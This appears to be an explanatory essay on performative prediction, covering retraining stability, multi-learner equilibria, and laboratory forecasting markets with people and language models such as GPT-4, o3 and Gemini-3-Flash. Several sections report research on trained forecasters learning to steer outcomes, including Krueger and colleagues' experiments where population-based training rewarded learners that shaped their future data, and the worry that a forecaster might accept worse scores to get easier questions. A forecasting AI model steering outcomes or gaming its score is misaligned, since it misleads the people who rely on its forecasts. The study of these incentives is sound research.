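The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity, which limits how far the outcomes can shift when the model changes by one unit
- β, the smoothness, which limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change
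- γ, the strong convexity, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum

The loss is the penalty that training is meant to minimise. If it curves sharply, a small shift in the data moves the best model only a little. If people also react weakly to the predictions, each refit makes a smaller correction than the one before. For a single probability under the quadratic score, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the slope of the response function stays below 1. The bank's slope reaches about 1.25, which is why retraining there can settle on either of two predictions.

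The milder response function from the forecasting game, f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, easily meets the condition. A lone forecaster optimising its score would publish 0.8, which exaggerates the honest forecast of 0.6. Retraining removes that exaggeration. Starting from 0.8, it gives 0.68, then 0.632, then 0.613, and soon settles at 0.6.

Dropping any one of the three requirements can stop retraining from settling. One counterexample uses a loss with no curvature, a straight line in the model's parameter. The best fit is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining jumps between the two ends forever, no matter how weakly people respond.

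Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling, so retraining never settles. For example, a health agency might vaccinate everyone if the forecast probability of an outbreak is at least one half, and do nothing otherwise. If vaccination always prevents the outbreak, and the outbreak always happens without it, a forecast of 0 leads to an outbreak, so the retrained model forecasts 1. The agency then vaccinates, no outbreak follows, and the next model forecasts 0. The forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1, and each is as wrong as possible. The 1954 proof that a correct public forecast exists doesn't apply because it requires the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast, and here the probability of an outbreak jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half.

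Such jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help. The actual graduation rate changes abruptly at the cutoff.

One natural fix is to refit on all the outcomes so far instead of only the latest ones. In the vaccination example, the forecasts become 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining methods that reuse earlier data reach a stable model in a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining does. In the bank example, however, pooling old data would slow the forecast's drift away from 0.6 without changing its direction.

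### Many forecasters learning from the same outcomes

Suppose a thousand developers each retrain a model every year to forecast runs on the same banks, and the newspaper publishes the average forecast. The forecasts may all differ in the first year. But every developer then sees the same share of banks suffer runs, and retraining makes every model predict that share. From the second year on, the thousand forecasts are identical, and their average moves towards 0.1 or 0.9, just as a single retrained model's forecast would.

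Small influence weights limited exaggeration in the forecasting game, but they don't prevent the drift here, because it doesn't depend on what any forecaster stands to gain. The forecasters move together because they are retrained on the same data.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general theory of several learners whose models jointly shape the data. One example is a group of mapping apps that forecast the same travel times, which depend on the routes all the apps recommend. The paper compares performatively stable equilibria, in which each learner takes the data as given, with Nash equilibria, in which each learner also accounts for its own effect on the data. In the game with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p and two equal forecasters, both report 0.60 at the stable equilibrium and 0.65 at the Nash equilibrium.

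Narang and colleagues expect simple retraining to lead to a stable equilibrium. They consider a Nash equilibrium more natural once algorithms are sophisticated enough to account for their own influence while learning. If they are right, better forecasting systems would move from honest forecasts towards exaggerated ones, at least where each system has substantial influence.

Their proof that retraining converges requires a joint version of the classic condition. Each learner has its own ratio εβ/γ, and the squares of these ratios must sum to less than 1. If every learner's ratio is 0.3, the guarantee covers eleven learners but not twelve. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) replaces part of this condition with a quantity that developers can estimate during training: how much each learner's gradient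 (the direction and size of its training adjustment) changes when the models change. The paper's method then adds curvature to each learner's loss until retraining settles.

One way to add curvature is to use a penalty that pulls every forecast towards a default value. Retraining then settles sooner, but generally at a number that is no longer the true probability. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

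Learners that influence the same outcome can also make it less predictable. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, imagine hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. Each fund adjusts its model a little after every round. With small enough adjustments, and under some technical conditions, the models converge to a stable point, which in this setting is also the optimal one. But for any fixed size of adjustment, the models become chaotic once their total influence passes a certain level. They never settle, and tiny differences in where they start can lead to very different paths. Total influence grows as more funds enter the market, so enough new entrants can cause chaos however small the adjustments are. In one simulation, the stable value was 0.7, but the models kept jumping around it without converging, and their prediction errors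 were also chaotic.

The effect of retraining depends on whether people follow the forecast or act against it. In Piliouras and Yu's model, higher predictions lower the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be busy. Each correction then overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. Depositors instead follow the forecast, withdrawing their money when it predicts a bank run. When higher predictions always raise the outcome, retraining can't overshoot in this way, because each refit moves the forecast in the same direction as the last until it reaches a fixed point. Runaway predictability is therefore a danger mainly when people follow forecasts, while instability arises mainly when they act against them.

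### A stable mixture, and what it leaves open

When the classic condition fails, finding a single stable model can be extremely hard even if one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them, and finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game is among the hardest. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and outcomes shift linearly with the model. They also showed that any method that repeatedly refits the model to the data it produces needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

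Finding a fixed point is difficult when there are many parameters or many linked forecasts. A computer can find one in moments for a single bank with a known response function, by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. But even complete knowledge of the response function might not be enough to find a fixed point for thousands of forecasts that all affect one another.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the forecaster randomise. Their result concerns learners with *no regret*. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight and judged on the same outcomes. A learner has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each outcome, has no regret when the loss is convex and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

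Suppose each forecast comes from a model picked at random from all those such a learner has published. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable, whatever the response function. Their proof relies on the fact that no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the guarantee holds even if the response function has jumps, and however strongly people react. It also holds if the public's reactions depend on the whole history of forecasts, as they would if depositors trusted the newspaper more after each accurate year, but it then applies to the sequence of published models rather than to a random mixture.

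The same proof works for any number of learners. If each has no regret on the outcomes it sees, the mixture of their joint histories is stable for all of them, however strong their combined influence. To use this mixture, the forecasters must all draw the same past round, so their forecasts remain correlated. The theorem's applications to gradient descent assume a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so they give an idealised account of how today's AI forecasters learn.

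Stability can be a weak guarantee, because it means only that no fixed alternative model would have had a lower loss on the outcomes that the mixture itself produced. In the vaccination example with pooled data, the forecasts approach one half, outbreaks happen about half the time, and no constant forecast would have done better on those outcomes. Yet after the first two rounds, an outbreak follows every forecast just below one half and never follows a forecast of exactly one half, so readers who took "50 per cent" at face value would be misled every time.

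A stable mixture may also carry no information about the world. The forecaster that picked at random which banks to warn about easily passes the test, because no constant forecast would have scored as well on the same outcomes. Forecasts of calm and forecasts of panic can both be stable, and a stable forecast can even be the least accurate one available, as in Perdomo's coin-toss example.

### Why ordinary training does not reward steering

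Retraining can make events more predictable by accident. It may also teach a forecaster to make them more predictable on purpose, depending on what the training signal contains.

If a forecaster raises its report p slightly, its expected quadratic score changes at the rate

−4(p − q) + f′(p)(4p − 2)

where q = f(p) is the true probability. The first term is the effect of being closer to or further from the truth. The second is the effect of moving the truth. At the best-scoring report of 0.8 in the example with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, the two terms are −0.48 and +0.48. Ordinary training records the outcome and then asks how the forecast should have differed, with the outcome held fixed. It therefore supplies only the −0.48, which pushes the report back down. The push stops only where p = q, at a fixed point.

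This is the main reply to the worry that training for accuracy produces manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their setting, retraining, gradient descent and no-regret learning all lead to fixed points or close to them. The reply addresses the worry about exaggeration but not the worry about which fixed point the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, retraining can lead to either of two fixed points.

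It also covers only what the training signal rewards directly. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a trained forecaster could still end up steering outcomes: searching over possible forecasts, selection between models, generalising from historical data, and training without gradients.

A forecaster that searches would consider several reports, estimate what each would cause, and publish the one with the highest expected score. In the bank example, it would predict a run with certainty. Developers might build such a search deliberately, or a model might learn it because search is useful for many other tasks.

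Training without gradients can reward steering directly. If a system tries out various reports, publishes them, and repeats the ones that scored well, the scores include each report's effect on readers. Some forms of reinforcement learning work this way. Applied to live forecasts with the milder response function, they would tend towards 0.8. If the system trains only on questions that were settled before it answered, its reports can't change the outcomes, so training doesn't reward steering.

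### Selection between models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested what happens when developers add selection to ordinary training. It used small tasks in which a learner could do well either by solving the task as intended or by changing its own future data.

In one task, the learner guesses two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Population-based training trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this method, large populations often learned to guess badly in one round to make the next one easier,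 even though the measure of success was the same and each learner's own training still used only the current round's results.

The other task was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner trained only for immediate reward should always defect. Nearly all learners did so under ordinary training, but many cooperated under population-based training.

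This happened even when selection took place after every round, too soon for a learner to benefit from looking ahead. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it tends to have a higher score when selection happens. Selection then favours cooperation because it is correlated with high scores, even though it doesn't cause them in that round. The same correlation also produced cooperation in Q-learning, a standard method, without any selection between models. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An evidential reasoner might also choose to cooperate, but these tiny learners did so without any reasoning.

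The researchers also simulated a news site whose recommender predicted which articles visitors would click. Showing an article increased visitors' interest in its topic, and visitors who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed visitors' interests more and the make-up of the audience faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of visitor within a few hundred steps. These extra changes appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that training can't teach weak predictors to raise their accuracy by changing the audience or its interests.

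Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by rotating learners through separate copies of the task, so that if a learner made the future easier, a competing learner would benefit. This brought the behaviour close to normal levels in the two small tasks, except in some small populations under very frequent selection, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method did not work well on the simulated news site.

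Something similar to the remedy happens naturally when all the competing models forecast the same bank. A version that exaggerates alone then helps its rivals, as in the forecasting game, so it is less likely to be selected. The danger is greater when each version has its own readers. If a company gives different versions to customers in two countries and then keeps the more accurate one, it can end up keeping the version that made its own customers more predictable.

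The experiments used very small models and tasks designed so that a model could score better by steering the outcome, so the results don't show how often large language models would do so. They do show that a developer can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether training will reward steering.

### What a forecaster learns from the past

Many forecasters train on historical data, which their own forecasts did not affect. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes point out that such data can't show how a system will behave once people read its forecasts. A system that honestly reports its estimate and one that reports whatever will score best give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when a forecast can change the outcome.

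Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce a model that honestly reports its estimates rather than one that maximises its score. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising one must then do further calculations to decide what to report. Those calculations bring no benefit in training, so training may favour simply reporting the estimate. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, something other than the score would have to determine which one an honest model reports.

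The simplicity argument is plausible but fairly weak. It compares two habits as they are once learned, and a very capable system might already do the extra calculations for other purposes. Rubi and Johannes doubt that a forecaster that ignores the effects of its answers entirely would arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes one more likely. They also worry that a system that aims for accuracy across all its answers might accept a worse score today to get people to ask it easier questions later.

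When there are several forecasters, having each ignore its own influence is not enough to rule out self-fulfilling predictions. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies, each with a system that predicts semiconductor prices as if nobody will read its own forecast but accounts for people reading the other's. If one system publishes a forecast that will not come true once people act on it, the other corrects for the reaction, and the first then responds to the correction. This process can end only at a fixed point, where the forecast comes true after people act on it, so the two systems together search for a self-fulfilling forecast.

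Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatises this dispute. A company builds a machine that predicts whatever its customers ask about, and the people around it argue over whether training for accuracy will lead it to make self-fulfilling predictions. One example from the debate about the story is a customer who often asks what they will do next and tends to do whatever the machine predicts. The first predictions make the customer's behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, its next predictions fit better, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The machine and the customer reach a fixed point together, much as the newspaper and its depositors did, even though nothing in the machine is designed to search for one.

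The machine might also learn to anticipate this process. After seeing many banks drift from 0.55 to 0.1, it could publish 0.1 for the next bank straight away. It would be accurately predicting where its own influence leads, and the developers would never see the gradual drift that might have warned them.

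## Laboratory markets that pay people and language models for accurate forecasts

Unlike a retrained model, which revises its forecasts by a fixed procedure, people and language models that reason before answering can forecast however they like. They might therefore notice that they jointly influence an outcome and use that influence. For more than twenty years, economists have paid small groups of people to forecast prices that depend almost entirely on the group's own forecasts, and since 2024 they have run the same experiments with language models. In most of these experiments, participants earn money only for accuracy.

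### Six forecasters and one price

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, each participant plays an adviser to a large investor or producer. Usually six participants share a market for about 50 rounds. In each round they submit price forecasts, a computer makes the trades that follow from those forecasts, and everyone sees the resulting price. Participants can't communicate or see one another's forecasts. They usually know whether higher forecasts raise or lower the price, but not the exact equation. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) points out that because participants only forecast, researchers can't mistake poor trading for poor forecasting when the price fails to settle.

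The usual payment for a round is

1300 − (1300/49) × (price − forecast)²

or zero if that is negative. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and a forecast that misses by 7 or more earns nothing.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) compared two kinds of market that differ only in the direction of the feedback:

- Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise
- Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

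The positive-feedback market resembles a stock market, where investors who expect a high price buy more and push the price up. The negative-feedback market resembles farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more, and the extra supply lowers the price. If everyone forecasts 60, the price in both markets is 60, plus small random noise with a standard deviation of half a point. Economists call 60 the fundamental price because, in the stock market, it equals the value of the asset's future dividends.

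Suppose all six participants start by forecasting 50 and then always forecast the last price they saw. Without the noise, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | Forecast, positive feedback | Price, positive feedback | Forecast, negative feedback | Price, negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 50.48 | 50.00 | 69.52 |
| 2 | 50.48 | 50.93 | 69.52 | 50.93 |
| 3 | 50.93 | 51.36 | 50.93 | 68.64 |

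Under positive feedback, the forecasters' predictions are far from the fundamental price, but they miss the actual price by less than half a point and earn the forecasters about 1,295 points a round. Under negative feedback, forecasters using the same rule miss the actual price by 18 to 20 points and earn nothing.

If everyone forecasts the same number, the error is one twenty-first of that number's distance from 60 under positive feedback (the stock market) and almost twice the distance itself under negative feedback (the farm market). Forecasters who all predicted 90 would still earn about 1,246 points each in the stock market. Almost any price is therefore close to self-fulfilling there, but only 60 is in the farm market.

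The feedback also determines whether a participant should copy the others. If five participants forecast 50, the sixth does best to forecast about 50.6 under positive feedback and about 66.8 under negative feedback. Investors, who face positive feedback, are therefore what we earlier called trackers, like bank depositors. Farmers face negative feedback and are hermits, like drivers who avoid a busy road.

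### How people agree on a wrong price

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, studied a positive-feedback market in which the price depends on forecasts of the next period's price. Participants in every group came to use a common forecasting strategy. According to *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008), the experiment had fourteen groups of six people, each forecasting for 51 periods. The price oscillated around the fundamental price in eleven groups, and the swings seemed to be shrinking by the end in only four of those. The price slowly approached the fundamental in two other groups, and a typing error made the result unclear in the last one.

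Those participants had to keep their forecasts between 0 and 100. In a 2008 follow-up without that known limit, several markets had large bubbles, with prices of almost 16 times the fundamental value.

A bubble in this market could in theory be perfectly predictable. Suppose the price is 70 and everyone expects its distance above 60 to grow by 5 per cent each period, the market's interest rate. The price then goes from 70 to 70.5 to about 71.03, and every forecast is exactly right. Any positive starting distance works, so this market has infinitely many self-fulfilling price paths, at least until the price hits a limit. The people in the 2008 experiment mostly did not follow such a path. Their bubbles grew faster than 5 per cent a period and then collapsed, which made the price hard to forecast.

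The experiment by Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues shows how much the direction of feedback matters. Their 2004 working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describes 78 participants in thirteen groups, six with negative feedback and seven with positive. With negative feedback, the price swung widely for a few rounds and in most groups settled near 60 well before the tenth. With positive feedback, participants agreed with one another almost immediately, often after a single round, but on prices that drifted slowly around 60. In two of the seven groups, the price seemed to hover above 60.

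The forecasters' earnings were close to the maximum in both kinds of market. To see how a group can be wrong about the fundamental and still earn so much, it helps to split its average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = disagreement + shared error

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from the group's average forecast. Shared error is the squared distance of that average from the price. If six people in the positive-feedback market forecast 68, 69, 70, 70, 71 and 72, their average is 70 and the price is 69.52. Disagreement is 1.67 and shared error is 0.23. On average, each person loses 44 points to disagreement and 6 to shared error.

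If all six had forecast 70, they would have earned 44 points more. If they had all forecast the fundamental price instead, they would have earned only another 6. Under this kind of feedback, paying for accuracy strongly rewards agreement but adds little for agreeing on the fundamental price. Under negative feedback, if all six forecast 70, the price would be 50.48 and each would have a squared error of 381, large enough that they would earn nothing.

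Participants could end up agreeing without understanding any of this. Heemeijer and colleagues found that people in the positive-feedback markets tended to follow trends, expecting on average that the price would move again by about two thirds of its last change. If the price has just risen from 62 to 64, that rule gives a forecast of about 65.3, and if everyone uses it, the price becomes 65.1. The forecast of a further rise has caused most of the rise, and it earns almost full pay. With negative feedback, the same forecast would produce a price of about 55, so anyone following trends would quickly learn to stop. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* reproduces both patterns with a model in which forecasters switch to whichever simple rule has recently done best. Trend-following does best under positive feedback, while a more cautious rule that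 adapts to past prices does best under negative feedback.

### Weaker feedback and longer horizons

People don't always agree on a wrong price under positive feedback. Sonnemans and Tuinstra wanted to know why prices in these markets fail to settle when guesses in a very similar game usually get close to the equilibrium within four or five rounds. In that game, players pick numbers, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

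The researchers changed the market one step at a time to make it more like the guessing game. Prices did not settle when they paid only the most accurate participant in each round, or when they also revealed the price equation. Prices did settle when they weakened the feedback, so that a one-point increase in the average forecast raised the price by 0.67 points instead of 0.95. All six groups in that version, which had the price equation and ordinary accuracy pay, quickly reached the fundamental price.

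The payment formula helps to explain the result. With the weaker feedback, a group that agrees on a forecast of 90 gets a price of 80, so it misses by 10 and earns nothing. With the stronger feedback, the same forecast would bring the price to within 1.4 of 90, close enough for the wrong consensus to survive.

In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022) varied how far ahead people had to forecast. Their 240 participants traded chickens that laid eggs, a story that made the underlying finance model harder to recognise. Participants worked in groups of ten, and each forecast either the next period's price or the average price over the next ten periods. The researchers ran 63 markets, lasting 20 to 60 periods each. They judged a price to be converging if its estimated final distance from the fundamental value was significantly smaller than its estimated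 starting distance.

| Share of forecasters looking ten periods ahead | Strength of feedback | Markets where the price moved closer to the fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 7 of 18 |
| 30 per cent | 0.86 | 11 of 18 |
| 50 per cent | 0.82 | 10 of 13 |
| All | 0.75 | 13 of 14 |

With only short-horizon forecasters, the average gap between the price and the fundamental value was 56 percentage points larger than with only long-horizon forecasters. In markets split evenly between the two groups, long-horizon forecasters disagreed more with one another, with a spread of about 16 per cent of the average forecast, compared with 6 per cent among short-horizon forecasters.

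Evans and colleagues conclude that disagreement helped to stabilise prices by making it harder for the group to settle on a false trend. More than half of the short-horizon participants made forecasts consistent with trend-chasing, while over a third of the long-horizon ones gradually adjusted their forecasts towards recent prices. The explanation is plausible, but longer horizons also weakened the feedback, as the table shows. Sonnemans and Tuinstra had already found that weaker feedback can be enough to stabilise prices. The mixed markets give the explanation some support, because both types of forecaster faced the same price and still behaved differently, but it isn't possible to tell from them how much of the stability came from disagreement alone.

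The short-horizon groups also relied on irrelevant information. Each group played several markets in turn, and the researchers changed the dividend, and therefore the fundamental price, between markets. Yet the estimated starting price in a new market correlated at 0.66 with the average price at the end of the previous one. In markets with mostly short-horizon forecasters, these old prices and the first price of the new market also helped determine where the price ended up. Forecasting earnings did not differ significantly between the treatments, so relying on these prices did not noticeably reduce anyone's pay.

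### Language models in the same markets

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the experiment of Heemeijer and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six copies of one model forecast for 50 rounds, with instructions close to those the human participants had received. The researchers varied how random the models' answers were and how many of its own earlier replies each copy could see. Every copy always had the full list of past prices and its own past forecasts.

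When copies of a model could see at least three earlier replies, the direction of feedback mattered much as it did for people. Under negative feedback, people usually reached the fundamental price within ten rounds, GPT-4 within 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 in about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, as one human group did, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings. Both models followed trends under positive feedback but mostly ignored them under negative feedback. Copies of a model also differed less from one another than people did. When GPT-4 could see only one earlier reply, it did not settle under either kind of feedback.

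Early studies suggested that language models would make markets calmer. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a different design, in which models traded an asset themselves and earned a bonus for each price forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. The older models tested tended to produce smaller bubbles than people do. A forecaster that also trades has another way to influence the price, so this experiment is further from the case of forecasters paid only for accuracy.

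*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the 2008 market, where people had produced the largest bubbles. Six copies of the same model forecast the price for 50 periods. The fundamental price was again 60, and forecasts could not exceed 1,000, though this limit was disclosed to a model only if it tried to exceed it. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They also tested whether each copy's forecasts were biased, meaning they differed systematically from the actual prices.

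The table gives the results for the 2008 human groups and nine of the models.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
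| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles but made biased forecasts, and most had small swings or mispricing.

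The bubbles came from models of middling ability that extrapolated aggressively. Saxena and colleagues ranked the models' ability by their average result on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. To measure extrapolation, they showed each model the same gently accelerating price history and recorded how high it expected the price to go. Weaker models didn't extend trends strongly enough to sustain a bubble, while the strongest generally worked out the fundamental price and forecast that.

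An experiment with Qwen3-14B, which can be set to answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, supports this explanation. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to consider curved trends, such as exponential growth, bubbles formed in 52 per cent of another 40 markets. More reasoning made this model's group forecasts worse because it helped each copy extend a trend that the copies were creating together.

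Copies of a bubble-forming model did coordinate. When their errors are split into disagreement and shared error, the shared error is larger for every such model except o3-mini. But this agreement didn't make the price predictable, and the bubble-forming models' average squared errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than those of the models without bubbles. A shared mistake had little effect on pay in the slow-moving human markets, but in a fast bubble it cost the forecasters much of their pay, because even a small percentage error at a price of 800 is more than 7 points.

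### Markets that mix several models

Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets, each with one copy of each of six models. Two of the models always formed bubbles on their own, two always stayed at or near the fundamental price, and two did neither. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance element in the models' answers. Just over half of the mixed markets had a bubble, 30 per cent stayed calm throughout, and the rest had smaller swings. In 12 per cent of the runs, the bubble came only after a fairly calm first half.

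Bubbles could form with only two bubble-prone models because the others adapted. When the researchers put a single copy of GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, that copy first forecast 60. This earned little, and it soon switched to following the trend. That was a reasonable choice for a forecaster paid for accuracy, since the price was rising, but each additional trend-follower makes a trend stronger.

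The two newcomers adapted differently. GPT-5 Mini was cautious, and the average bubble rose more slowly than with six copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash based its forecasts on what it predicted the others would forecast, and bubbles became shorter and sharper. It earned 536 points a period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Both figures are far below the 1,300 points that each copy of Gemini-3-Flash earned in a market made up only of copies of that model.

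How a model behaves in a market with only copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave among different models. Gemini-3-Flash was perfectly accurate and informative among copies of itself, but it made another market more volatile by forecasting it fairly well. Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six different models, and mixed markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B had a bubble every time, so some mixed markets are more predictable.

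### Did anyone steer?

These markets meet most of the conditions for joint steering. Each forecaster controls a sixth of the average, all of them would benefit from a more predictable price, they meet for dozens of rounds, and some are copies of the same model. But they lack an important feature of the forecasting game, where a forecaster could raise its score by making the odds more lopsided. Participants in these markets forecast a price that is equally noisy at 60 and at 90, so within a single round, even a forecaster who knows the price equation gains nothing by exaggerating and does best to be exactly right.

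Over many rounds, steering could still earn forecasters more, because a steady price is easier to forecast than a swinging one. But the best steady price for the group is 60, and an honest forecaster who understood the market would also expect everyone to reach 60. A group that steered perfectly would therefore look just like six copies of Gemini-3-Flash, so we can't tell from the calm markets whether forecasters were steering. The bubbles are evidence against successful joint steering, since they cost everyone money.

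Most of the evidence fits plain extrapolation, since people followed trends and the models' written reasoning did too. In one GPT-3.5 bubble that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined closely, the price stopped rising when one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5 points, even though it had just written that it expected a further increase. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the randomness of the model's answers. An observer who saw only the numbers might have mistaken the lower forecast for an attempt to stop the bubble.

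A few participants in the study by Evans and colleagues said afterwards that they had tried to push the price down, some because they were earning little during a bubble. But they could also earn money from the eggs they consumed, and a high price gave them a reason to sell, so accuracy may not have been their motive.

In Sonnemans and Tuinstra's markets that paid only the best forecaster of each round, participants sometimes submitted forecasts of 999 or 1,000 when the price was below 100. One such forecast among five forecasts of 60 raises the price to about 209. Between 39 and 50 per cent of participants in those markets made at least one disruptive forecast, compared with about 1 to 11 per cent where everyone earned money for accuracy. The researchers suggest that some people hoped to win the next round by confusing their rivals, but participants who made disruptive forecasts won the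 following round about one time in six, as expected by chance. Paying people to beat one another seems to have encouraged some of them to make the price less predictable, while paying everyone for accuracy would encourage them to make it more predictable.

Ordinary accuracy pay also has a loophole. A forecaster earns nothing if it misses by more than 7 points, so one that expects to miss by more than that can make any forecast without losing any pay. In the market that Saxena and colleagues used, if five participants forecast 500, the sixth can lower the price by about 70 points by forecasting 60 instead of 500. A forecaster that values later earnings might use a round in which it expects to earn nothing to steady the price in later rounds. Gemini-3-Flash might have known enough to try this. It sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its instructions and which it had probably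 learned from published accounts of the experiment. But its explanations were about predicting the other forecasters, not about moving the price. It did make the bubbles sharper, but any accurate forecast of a rising price adds to the rise, so that isn't evidence that it intended to move the price.

None of these experiments changed a forecaster's own influence while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could easily do this with language models by giving a model the same price history many times and changing only its stated share of the average forecast, from zero to a sixth to a half. A model that extrapolates would give roughly the same answer each time. A model that optimizes only its accuracy this round would make a small correction for its own effect, about a tenth of a point in the example where the other five forecast 50. A model that steers would, when its share is large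 enough, be clearly less accurate now in order to make later prices easier to forecast.

A second test would use a market with two stable prices and more noise around one of them. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 point at the first price and 5 at the second, perfect forecasting would earn about 1,270 points a round at the first and 810 at the second. Researchers could tell the forecasters which price was less noisy and swap the noise levels between runs. Groups that steer should move to the less noisy price wherever they start. Groups that only extrapolate would also leave the noisier price more often, because the shocks there are larger, so the researchers would need to compare the results with a simulation of simple trend-following.

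### Signals that mean nothing

Economists have run laboratory markets with two possible prices to test whether an irrelevant public signal, known as a sunspot, could decide which price people settle on. The signal has no effect on costs, values or anything else that should matter, but if everyone expects the others to follow it, each person does best to follow it too.

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, gave buyers and sellers a market with a high-price equilibrium and a low-price one. Before each round of trading, participants heard a random announcement. When the announcement was a high or low forecast, traders could learn to settle on the matching price. When it was "sunshine" or "rain", they did not coordinate this way, apparently because they had no common understanding of which word went with which price. Traders followed the announcements more reliably when they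 submitted sealed bids than when they could watch one another's offers during the round and respond to those instead.

Participants in that experiment earned money from trading, not from forecasting, so it doesn't show what forecasters paid for accuracy would do. But it closely resembles the case of the bank with two predictable fixed points. The effective signal was a randomly chosen published forecast that contained no information about the market, much like the earlier, randomly drawn warnings about banks.

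## Rewards for agreement: peer prediction and majority-vote training

In the bank example, forecasts affected the outcome through depositors, who could withdraw their money, and in the laboratory markets through an equation that pulled the price towards 60. Some reward schemes have no such intermediate step. They reward each forecaster for matching what the others report, so the outcome being predicted is the group's own reports. In the terms of the bank example, f(p) = p for every p, so anything the whole group agrees on comes true by definition.

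People use such schemes because many questions have no answer to check against. Nobody can look up whether a hotel is pleasant or, for now, whether a war will break out by 2070. AI developers face the same difficulty when training a model on unsolved problems.

### Why a constant answer can pay more than honesty

Peer prediction, which dates from 2005, works because one person's experience is evidence about another's. A guest who finds a hotel room dirty should become more confident that the next guest will find it dirty too. If guests are suitably paid for matching each other's reports, each does best to report honestly, provided the others do.

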